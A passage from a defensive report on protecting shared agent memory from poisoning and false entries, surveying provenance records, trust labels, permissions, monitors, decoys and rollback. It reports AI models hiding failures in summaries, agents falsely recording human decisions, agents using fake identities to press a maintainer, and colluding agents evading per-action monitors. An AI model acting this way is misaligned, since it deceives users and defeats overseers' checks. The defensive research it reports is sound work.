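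In this case, the summary included the plan to invent the figures, so it did not deceive its reader, the next context. The risk was to the person who received the financial model. OpenAI's explanation is that hiding a failure can earn an AI model a better score in training, and that a summary lets the model keep hiding it after its context is reset.

During training, OpenAI's monitors flagged this behaviour in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and in 0.27% of those written by the later GPT-6 Astra. These training figures do not show how often the models deceive customers. The eightfold drop followed improvements in alignment training, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training. The measured drop also depends on what the monitors can recognise, and they could easily miss a short, reasonable-looking rule like the one in the literature review.

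## Provenance records and limits on who may write

Later agents take an inherited note more seriously if it appears to record a human's decision. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) recalls seeing roughly this line in a working agent's reasoning: "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had put the line in a document without adding its own name. Ward stopped the working agent and told it what he wanted, and it corrected the document.

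This has happened to him several times, and he sees no malice in it. Language models tend to write "we decided" or "you approved" when they describe a project that involves a human. An agent might challenge an outdated note, but it accepts one that attributes a decision to a person because it was trained to defer to people. He noticed the false record of a decision only because he happened to be reading along, and he cannot tell how many others he has missed.

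Some defences apply when an agent writes such entries. They record where each entry came from, restrict how untrusted entries can be used, and limit who may write.

### What goes into a provenance record

Suppose the online shop attaches a provenance record to each line of its status file. For "payments: passed", the record would contain:

1. The author's identity, under a name that belongs to the tester alone.
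2. The time of writing and the test run that the line describes.
3. The sources, here a link to the log of the payment check.
4. A hash, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from the line and all the details above. Changing a single letter gives a different hash.
5. A signature, which is a code the tester computes from the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, but only a holder of the secret key can produce it.

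At eight in the morning, the releaser would look up the tester's public key in a list that the tester cannot edit. It would recompute the hash, check the signature and confirm that the tester has permission to write this line. It would also check the date, because someone could copy an old, correctly signed "passed" into today's file. Finally, it would open the log.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a working memory system with similar records. Each record lists the agent that created the memory, how the memory arrived, the agent's trust score at the time, and every later change with its time and author. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Shub Argha, an engineer at the software company Arcade.dev, outlines a design in which a note about files also stores their hashes, so a reader can check whether the files have changed since the note was written.

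A stored hash would also have exposed the trick played on Ash, whose memory linked to a "constitution" that an outsider kept editing. Every edit would have changed the document's hash.

### What the record proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the tester's key signed this line and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the payment check passed, because the tester would have signed its false line too. The signature would also be valid if a prompt injection had hijacked the tester or a thief had copied its key. The link to the log is the most useful part of the record in this case, provided the releaser opens it.

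Entries can also be false even when every author is honest and correctly identified. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent read from a store and wrote its conclusions back. Once the experiment began, the agent wrote every new false record in good faith, and the proportion of false records still reached 99%.

A trust score can help with an author that changes its behaviour. In one test of SuperLocalMemory, an agent wrote normally at first, then began adding contradictory material, and its score fell by 72%. A plausible falsehood that contradicts nothing would probably not lower the score.

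The decision falsely attributed to Philip Ward is an easier case. A provenance record would have shown that an agent wrote "Phil decided", so later agents could have treated it as that agent's claim about him. A real decision would link to a message from his own account.

### Labels that follow information

A list of sources is most useful if something acts on it. Information-flow control attaches a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted" to each piece of data and restricts what a program may do with it. Anything derived from several pieces takes the lowest of their labels:

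label(summary) = min(label(note 1), label(note 2))

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply K. J. Biba's 1977 rule that low-integrity data must not influence actions that require high integrity. In their system, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so an attacker cannot make a false claim trusted by getting a model to rewrite it. The rule also covers decisions. If an untrusted email determines whether a payment goes out, the payment depends on untrusted data even if the user typed the amount.

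An agent may therefore use untrusted content as information but not as instructions. It can quote a supplier's email in a draft, but it cannot take the account number for a payment from that email. This rule is harder to apply when the agent has to make a judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that agents have to read data to decide anything, so false data can sway them without looking like a command. For example, a fake review that makes a kettle seem reliable gives the shopping agent no instructions, but it may still persuade the agent to buy the kettle.

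Labels can also get lost inside the model. After reading an untrusted page, a model may paraphrase a claim from it or act on the claim without quoting it. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tracker that looks for such influence, including when it passes through memory into later sessions. On 400 test scenarios, it traced the influence of untrusted sources much better than FIDES, an earlier labelling system. But it works offline, so it suits investigations better than immediate decisions.

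A simpler approach is to treat everything a model writes as untrusted once it has read untrusted material. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that doing this for a whole session would make most of an agent's memory unusable, and labels each memory separately instead.

### Merging a trusted and an untrusted note

Suppose an office assistant has two notes about a paper supplier:

- From the user, trusted: "Pay Harbour Paper into the account ending 41."
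- From an email, untrusted: "Harbour Paper's account now ends in 77. Invoices are due on the 5th."

To save space, the memory system merges the notes and keeps the newer value wherever they conflict. The result is "Harbour Paper: account ending 77, invoices due on the 5th." Without labels, the assistant treats this like any other note and pays whoever sent the email. Labels would mark the merged note as untrusted, so the assistant could not use it to make a payment.

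That prevents the theft, but the user's own instruction is lost. If the assistant asks for the account number again, the next merge may combine the user's answer with the untrusted note and make the answer untrusted too. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured this effect in a simulated back-office assistant. In runs that allowed such merges and had no planted content, an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 asked the user for input 130 times. In 55 of those cases, the user had already supplied the answer.

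The remedy is to keep the two notes separate and give the user's value priority over the other. The assistant can then pay the account ending 41 and still mention the due date in a draft. When Motwani applied this rule, no assistant asked for the same detail twice.

Provenance records also help with repairs. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without provenance, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that a model had saved were still in memory, because its notes did not show which document they came from, while with provenance none remained. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories were also removed.

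Other agents may have copied or summarized an entry in shared memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that a deletion has to reach those copies and summaries too. Researchers rarely test whether it does.

### A warning compared with a lock

A system can show provenance to the model, but this helps only if the model takes it into account. In August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* reported a test in which a warning that stored context had come from another agent reduced one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The Foundation calls this a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary".

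The figures come from Argha's abstract for a conference talk. The abstract calls the test controlled, but doesn't name the models, give the number of trials or define contamination. It also says that some classes of attack remain unsolved. The result is therefore good evidence that a warning can help, but a poor guide to how much it would help elsewhere. Even if the figure is accurate, 33.3% is high for a defence, because an attacker can plant more than one note.

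The warning is only more text in the model's input, and the model may ignore it or give more weight to a planted note. A permission enforced outside the model does not depend on what the model concludes. If the model tries to make a payment, for example, separate software checks the source of the account number and can block the payment. *APPA* (2026), another labelling system, follows the principle that a model may propose any action but "cannot manufacture authorization".

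Motwani compared the two approaches. Each run simulated 60 sessions in which an assistant read documents and later handled requests such as paying an invoice. Some documents contained planted instructions or false details, for a total of 150 per model across five runs. The table shows how many of these later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced outside it |
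|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For four of the six models, the label alone was nearly enough to prevent the use of untrusted notes. All six preferred a trusted note to an untrusted one whenever they could see both and used either. They differed when a request called for action and only untrusted notes were available. Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku never used them, while Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases.

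An operator may not know how a model treats labels, and an update could change how it does. Enforcement removes that uncertainty but still depends on the user, who must confirm an untrusted value before the system acts on it. All of Llama's remaining failures happened when the simulated user approved a false value, which it did 10% of the time. When it approved half of the false values, Llama's failure rate rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and fixed, so a determined attacker could do better against the models that relied on labels alone.

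### What enforcement costs

With enforcement on and no attacker present, Motwani's assistants correctly completed 86% of requests without involving the user, down from 100% for three of the models. Each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's real account number, required one exchange with the user, after which the system treated it as the user's own statement. The 105 requests included 15 such facts, which accounts for the missing 14%. Enforcement is therefore more disruptive when an agent needs many new outside facts, and it would be more so if users didn't know the answers.

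Girrens and Wang's system is stricter. It writes a complete plan before reading any outside data, checks the labels of everything the plan would use, and rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach a protected action. It cannot ask the user for approval.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends a pattern that Simon Willison proposed and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains. In this pattern, one model has tools but never sees untrusted data, while a second model reads that data but has no tools. The first model can pass on untrusted values without reading them. *PerMIT* lets it read a value only after a person or another model has approved the value's exact contents.

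The table compares results with and without each defence. For PerMIT, "without" means an ordinary searchable memory, and "with" means that the model approved or rejected values itself. The two systems' scores come from different tests, so they are not comparable.

| System and setting | Successful attacks, without and with | Usefulness, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| SPA's labels, single requests | 0.4%, then 0.0% | 53.0%, then 29.0% |
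| SPA's labels, linked requests | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 62.5%, then 35.3% |
| PerMIT, Kimi K2.5 | 80%, then 0% | 68%, then 91% |
| PerMIT, GPT-5.4 | 20%, then 0% | 99%, then 83% |

SPA's labels nearly halved its usefulness because many ordinary tasks, such as paying the amount on an invoice, require acting on outside information, which the labels forbid. The labels prevented very few attacks because planning in advance had already stopped almost all of them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks barely tested delayed memory poisoning, where labels might help more.

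The comparison changed both the memory and the defence, so PerMIT's higher usefulness with Kimi probably comes from a better way of searching memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so that part of the test can't show whether the defence improves security.

Jiang and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that the user typed every value reaching a sensitive tool or someone approved it for that tool. The proof assumes that the labels are accurate and that the approval screen shows the true value. It does not cover whether the approval was wise, and they note that trust in their system means provenance and authorisation, "not factual correctness". An approval also carries over to later uses of the same tool, so an account number approved for one payment could be used in another.

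### Permission to write

Besides labeling entries to restrict how readers use them, a system can use write permissions to block some entries. The shop could let only the tester edit the status file and let the releaser and the cleaner read it. It could also give each agent its own namespace, a separate folder that others can read but not change. A false test result in the cleaner's folder would then not mislead the releaser, which would look for results only in the tester's folder.

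*AgentKernel* keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly authorises sharing. Other systems in the *Always-On Agents* survey set permissions by role and by field, so a support agent might be able to change a customer's address but not the bank account. But isolated agents repeat one another's work. In a demonstration Argha describes, a coding agent needed 30 steps and $1.31 to answer a question about an unfamiliar project, while an agent that could read its predecessor's notes needed 5 steps and $0.16.

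Permissions and signatures require each agent to have its own credentials. When many agents use one login, as they did in OpenAI's package store, the system cannot give them different rights or tell which one wrote an entry. Permissions also have to be current. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 spending limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a deal above the new limit.

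None of this would have stopped the tester, which had its own account and permission to edit the file. The shop could solve its problem by no longer having the tester report results. The program that runs the payment check could sign its own result, and the releaser could accept only results with that signature.

Software developers already use provenance records to protect their supply chain, the steps by which code from many authors becomes a finished product. The computer that builds a package signs an attestation, a statement of which source code it used and how it built the package. Anyone who installs the package can check that it matches the attestation. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has supported attestations since 2023. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that agent memory needs similar controls because it also has producers, versions, dependencies and consumers.

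Signatures would have helped with the altered programs that OpenAI's agents put in the package store, because a reader that required the original publisher's signature would have rejected them, whatever their names. An attestation would have been little use against the agent that used fake identities to press a GitHub maintainer to approve malicious code. If the maintainer had agreed, the malicious code would have been part of the source, and the package would have matched it exactly.

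### When the environment spans several organisations

All these measures need someone who can issue identities and refuse entries. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common authority the agents are under.

| Setting | Example | Who can set the rules |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The shop's status file | The organisation |
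| Several organisations share a framework | An online marketplace or a joint codebase | The members together, or the platform's operator |
| Open environment | The public web | Nobody for all participants |

An organisation can misjudge which setting it is in. A company that runs all its own agents may believe it controls the whole system, but a customer can write to its help desk through an agent the company does not control.

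Reid and colleagues divide a framework shared by organisations into an agreement, which sets out what members owe one another, including who settles disputes, and infrastructure, which makes some of those rules hard to break. For reconstructing incidents that cross company boundaries, they recommend a shared identity system, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each member signs for its own agents. A signature commits the member to its account, so others can hold it responsible if the account turns out to be false, but Reid and colleagues caution that it "does not prove the action happened".

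Members also have to agree on what their records mean. Two companies can both use a field called "authorised", one to mean that a manager has approved a purchase and the other to mean only that the buyer has enough money. A reader who confuses the two meanings will misread the record even if every signature is valid.

In an open environment, no one can require strangers to identify themselves or sign anything. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Moltbook also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after a reader had vetted it. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat everything in such places as untrusted, and either restrict their agents to narrow tasks or use services that voluntarily follow common standards. For example, a public directory of tools could publish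 its authors' signatures. Reid and colleagues analysed possible controls but did not test them, and they make no policy recommendations.

Readers could also vouch for entries themselves. In the shared version of PerMIT, each approval counts as a signed endorsement, and an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks once N users have endorsed it. If an attacker controls f identities, at least N − f honest reviewers must also approve a false entry. If each of them independently catches it with probability q, the chance that they all miss it is

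(1 − q)^(N − f)

If an entry needs ten endorsements, the attacker has three fake identities, and honest reviewers catch 60% of false entries, a false entry has about a 0.2% chance of getting all ten. With eight fake identities, the chance is 16%, and with ten, the attacker needs no honest reviewer. The full system adds a panel for disputed entries, which gives a false entry a second way to be accepted.

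In a trial with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted injections gained enough endorsements. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, as copies of one model tend to do. Their calculation also assumes a limit on how many identities an attacker can have, but in an open environment there is no authority to enforce that limit.

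## Monitoring the environment and cross-checking what it says

Permissions and signatures could not keep the tester's false line out of the shop's status file, but the shop had several hours to find the line before the releaser read it. Dash and colleagues point out that monitoring a memory store after each write can catch a bad entry before any agent retrieves and acts on it.

### Comparing the environment with a known good state

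An integrity monitor can keep a trusted copy of an environment, or just hashes of its files, and report every difference. This catches even a one-letter edit to something that shouldn't change, such as a published package or an agent's standing instructions. It helps less with files that agents rewrite every day, because someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. It would also have missed the tester's edit, which matched the previous day's copy.

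*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured what inspecting the environment adds to reviewing an agent's record. A language model, the record judge, read the task, the agent's actions and its final message. The state judge used the same model but saw only what the agent had left behind, such as files and browser data. Of 127 harmful episodes, both judges caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the record judge caught 10, and neither caught 18.

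In one episode the agent replaced a user's payment card with another, but the record showed only that it had saved a card. The state judge missed a deletion because it had no copy of the earlier state and could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also missed episodes in which an agent obeyed a planted instruction but left the environment unchanged.

Flagging an episode whenever either judge objected caught 86% of the harms. But it also raised false alarms on 15 of 86 harmless episodes, compared with 6 for the record judge alone. A single judge with both kinds of evidence caught slightly fewer harms than the pair. On one set of 150 episodes, this single judge made about half as many tool calls as the state judge, apparently because it already had an account of what had happened.

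### Watching for unusual changes

A monitor can also learn what ordinary writing looks like and flag departures from it. *SuperLocalMemory* lists an abnormal number of writes and content that contradicts established facts as warning signs. It says the hardest writer to catch is one that behaves well for a long time before adding false entries. Detecting a small shift in noisy numbers can take hundreds of independent checks.

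*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on 1,227 cases of memory poisoning, using ten language models. The table shows how often the planted material led a model to give the attacker's answer. The novelty filter looks for records unlike the others, and the consistency check looks for contradictions. Both ran before the memory system stored a record, though a monitor could apply similar checks afterwards.

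| Defence | One false record | Several records, harmful only together | One record, dormant until a certain task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Novelty filter | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Consistency check | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Both, plus weighting by source | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The novelty filter did little against a single false record, which can look like any other fact. The consistency check almost eliminated that attack but was less effective when the harm depended on several records or a later task. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that an attacker can also plant many similar forgeries until they become the norm. A genuine entry would then look unusual.

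Some systems compare the reasoning in related memories and reject the memory that disagrees with the others. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), this doesn't work for stores of plain facts, which contain no reasoning to compare.

### Planting values that nobody should change

A honeytoken is a fake item, such as a password, that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any use of it is strong evidence of an intruder. However, *PHANTOM* (2026) warns that skilled attackers can recognise decoys made from a generic template. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in test environments for agents. If an agent repeats one of these values, it has accessed something it was not meant to see.

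These decoys detect access. To detect tampering, the owner of a shared environment could plant entries whose correct values the monitor knows, and check regularly that they are unchanged. If there are m real entries and k decoys, and a tamperer changes one at random, the chance that it hits a decoy is

k / (m + k)

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses this formula for fake passwords. With 10 decoys among 990 real entries, one random change has a 1% chance of hitting a decoy, and 100 changes have about a 65% chance of hitting at least one. The method is therefore suited to detecting widespread tampering. It would almost certainly miss a targeted change to one supplier's account number, and it would not detect a new false entry, because adding one leaves the decoys unchanged.

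In a store that agents read for information, a convincing decoy can also mislead an honest agent, so the system has to keep decoys out of ordinary search results without making them recognisable to a tamperer.

### Checking a claim against an independent source

A plausible falsehood may pass all these checks. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the user had 20. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system rejected none of the 360 false statements, though it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test. The wording wasn't suspicious, so a screener would have needed the correct number of playlists to detect that error.

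A monitor could check the entry against evidence outside it, such as the number of playlists in the user's account. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* takes this approach, comparing the actions reported in an entry with what happened.

The second source has to be independent of the first. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time, but if one copies the other, that rises to 10% and their agreement adds no evidence. Karunanidhi repeated each false statement in three differently worded conversations, so an agent that counted matching memories would have found plenty of apparent support.

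When no independent source exists, a system can favour entries from trusted channels. Karunanidhi found that his own product's default setting for doing this made no detectable difference. A stronger setting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the same setting favoured other entries over them, and accuracy fell to 4%.

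### Harm that appears only in the combined state

Suppose one agent gives the whole company access to a folder so that colleagues can read a timetable, and another moves customer records into that folder to free up space. A monitor that follows each agent separately sees two ordinary actions. To catch the leak, a monitor has to check who can now read the customer records.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what separate monitoring can achieve. Let ε measure how far harmful pieces differ statistically from harmless ones, in the form in which the monitor sees them. For any monitor that judges one piece at a time,

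detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

If ε is 0.02 and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it can catch at most 3% of harmful ones. A more capable model can't exceed this limit unless it has access to more information.

Hu and Wang then tested an existing prompt-injection detector on attacks split into several pieces. They measured the chance that the detector would rate a random attack piece as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 82–84% when the pieces still contained visible clues and about 50% when each piece looked harmless. Joining the pieces into one text didn't help. Another method, which examined whether the pieces fitted together, separated the attacks perfectly.

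In full runs with four models, attacks made of harmless-looking pieces succeeded 58–100% of the time against monitors that checked each piece separately. A monitor that checked the assembled result in readable form blocked them all, but the researchers had told it how the attacker disguised the pieces, which a real defender would have to work out. The experiments covered only harmful code, so they do not show how well a monitor would recognise a misleading story spread over several documents.

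*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when agents fixed different faults in one shared copy of a program. A monitor that judged each action reduced the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. When two agents worked together, their attacks succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. The pair succeeded 34% of the time against a second monitor that remembered earlier actions, so memory is not enough if the monitor still judges one action at a time.

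Combined monitoring also requires someone who can see all the parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes merging, in chronological order, the records of all the agents a company controls, but outside agents remain a black box. Reid and colleagues call this a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that spans several companies. They suggest that organisations sharing a framework should require members to report incidents to one another.

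### Why most alarms can be false

When hostile writes are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it classifies nearly every entry correctly. Suppose agents make 10,000 writes a day to a shared store and five are hostile. A monitor that catches 95% of the hostile writes and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about five real alarms a day and about 100 false ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless |
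|---|---|---|
| Writes per day | 5 | 9,995 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 4.75 | 99.95 |
| Also flagged by a second check | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The monitor raises about 105 alarms a day, of which about 5 are real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need nearly nine hours to review them all. With so many false alarms, the reviewer may soon start dismissing them without looking. OpenAI's staff had several warnings about the message board in its package store and investigated some of them, but nobody in charge understood what they meant.

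The last row adds a second, independent check, which is assumed to confirm 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about nine alarms a day, nearly half of them real. But the two checks together miss about three hostile writes every four days, compared with one for the first check alone. If the second check uses the same model to read the same text, it may repeat the first one's mistakes and remove few false alarms.

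Triage means deciding which alarms to examine first. Suppose that four-fifths of the hostile writes, but only a tenth of the false alarms, concern payments, software releases or permissions. A person who starts with those alarms has about 14 to examine, of which about 4 are real. The other 91 alarms include roughly one more hostile write, which may do less damage before anyone reviews it.

*MEMSAD* (2026) suggests a way to make the second check faster. A statistical test first screens each entry in less than a thousandth of a second, and a language model, which takes about 1.2 seconds per entry, reads only the borderline ones. Reading all 10,000 writes would take the language model over three hours, while reading 105 would take about two minutes. The two methods also look at different features of an entry, so they are less likely to both be wrong about the same one.

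Tests on agent memory show how much the false-alarm rate matters. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines a detector that flags sessions in which an agent retrieves a memory and then sends a message. Successful attacks follow this pattern, but so does ordinary email. The detector flagged 25–58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. A rule that flagged unfamiliar recipients also raised false alarms, flagging all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses.

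Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four memory defences on conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that screened each message before storage wrongly blocked 0.4%. A filter that checked memories when the agent retrieved them dropped 2.2%, and 15% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer checked 50 dropped memories and found good reason to drop only 2. These losses did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers, and running all four defences added 4.5% to the amount of text the models processed.

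A stricter setting can make a monitor look safe while making the memory useless. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, which kept poison out of the memory but also stopped it from storing anything new.

### What defences cost a team of agents

Developers can also ask the agents to watch for bad instructions. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents started work, the researchers sent one a malicious instruction and observed whether it spread through the agents' messages and led to an explosion.

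Some agents had a safety instruction, and others had a "vaccine", a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely. The passive versions encouraged agents to refuse, while the active versions also encouraged them to stop the malicious instruction from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they carried out. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models.

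| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" in the title, meaning lost cooperation, therefore came from the instructions. One version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion when it had a safety instruction, but accepted only 17–26% of harmless requests, down from 92%. The active vaccine, which works the same way as memory poisoning, gave the best protection on average without measurably reducing cooperation.

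Accepting odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation, because a team can refuse some and still finish its work. Hagag and colleagues instead measured finished work, using newer models, and their results suggest that some defences reduce it more than others. In the shared coding task, the agents' fix rate fell by 9.2 percentage points when a separate model summarised tool results before the agents saw them. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and fixed about as many faults as before. Making the monitor less sensitive removed those false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

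Safety instructions were less useful here than in the laboratory. They reduced one model's compliance with harmful requests in a web browser from 36% to 7%, but had no measurable effect on the compromised coding agent. None of the four defences worked against every attack. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably do better.

Neither experiment shows that vaccines would help agents recognise a false entry in a shared file. Peigné and colleagues tested instructions sent as messages, and earlier experiments showed that agents who doubt a claim in conversation may accept it when they read it from memory.

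### Restoring an earlier state

Once someone finds a bad entry, the simplest repair is to restore a backup. This removes every bad entry made since the backup, including any the monitor missed, but it also erases the legitimate work done in that time. A subtle change may also go unnoticed until it is older than all the backups. If the shop keeps copies for two weeks and discovers a false entry after three, every copy contains it.

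Restoring a store also does not undo changes outside it. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent's checkpoint, or saved state, does not generally restore things such as mailboxes and payment systems. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions by whether a system can restore the earlier state exactly, can compensate for the action, can recover only with difficulty, or cannot undo the action at all. Exact restoration requires a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested method for doing so, and protection for later work.

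A more selective repair removes entries by their origin. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven repair procedures on a memory store with 30 planted bad entries. The score measured how well each procedure removed bad entries, kept useful ones and prevented the bad ones from returning, so doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Searching for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false facts looked plausible. Neither method would have removed the tester's line, which looked normal and came from a trusted agent.

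### Tracing everyone who relied on a bad entry

Deleting the tester's line would not bring back the old version of the software or refund the customers who paid twice. To repair the damage, the shop has to find out who read the line and what they did next. A log of reads and writes might show the following.

| Time | Agent | What it read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Tester | Results of the six checks | Wrote "payments: passed" |
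| 08:00 | Releaser | Status file | Published the new version |
| 12:00 | Cleaner | Status file | Deleted the old version |

The engineer finds every agent that read the false line, then everything those agents wrote or did. The engineer then repeats the search for readers of those later entries until nothing new turns up. A log of writes alone would list the same three actions but would not show that the release and the deletion both depended on the tester's line. The shop can withdraw the release and refund the customers, but it can recover the old version only if another copy exists.

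An agent may read a false entry without using it, so undoing everything that followed would destroy good work. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a repair method that deals with this in four steps:

1. It follows recorded links from the faulty memory to the claims, plans, actions and new memories that depended on it. Happening later is not enough to count as dependent.
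2. It keeps any conclusion that also rests on an unaffected source.
3. It removes the faulty memory and sets aside unsupported memories that repeat its false details.
4. It reruns only the steps needed to correct the final answer.

In 150 test cases, this procedure led to a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It also used 42% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after the language model's broader repairs. The rule in the second step is lenient enough that a travel plan with both a destination and a budget survives if one reliable source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

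The researchers identified the faulty memory for the method. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which agents received the same neutral request in every case and had to work out what to repair. In 56.1% of poisoned cases, the agents removed or corrected the malicious content and kept all the memories they needed.

Tracing also fails where the log has gaps. Leong points out that some systems insert memories into a model's input without the agent requesting them, so a log of the agent's tool calls does not show that the agent read them. The operator has to record those insertions separately. *MemTX* (2026), a system that withdraws a bad record along with everything derived from it, has the same limit, because "a derivation never written down is never repaired".

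A log of reads can also prevent some damage. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a system that rejects an agent's update if anything the agent read for it has since changed. If the shop had corrected the payments line while the releaser was preparing the new version, this rule could have stopped the release. The rule would not have helped if nobody had noticed that the line was false, because the line would not have changed since the releaser read it.

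Few systems can do much of this yet. *Always-On Agents* found that rollback was the rarest capability among the persistent agents it surveyed. Rollback includes reversing the decisions and side effects that a bad record caused. Reversing effects outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment, was even rarer.
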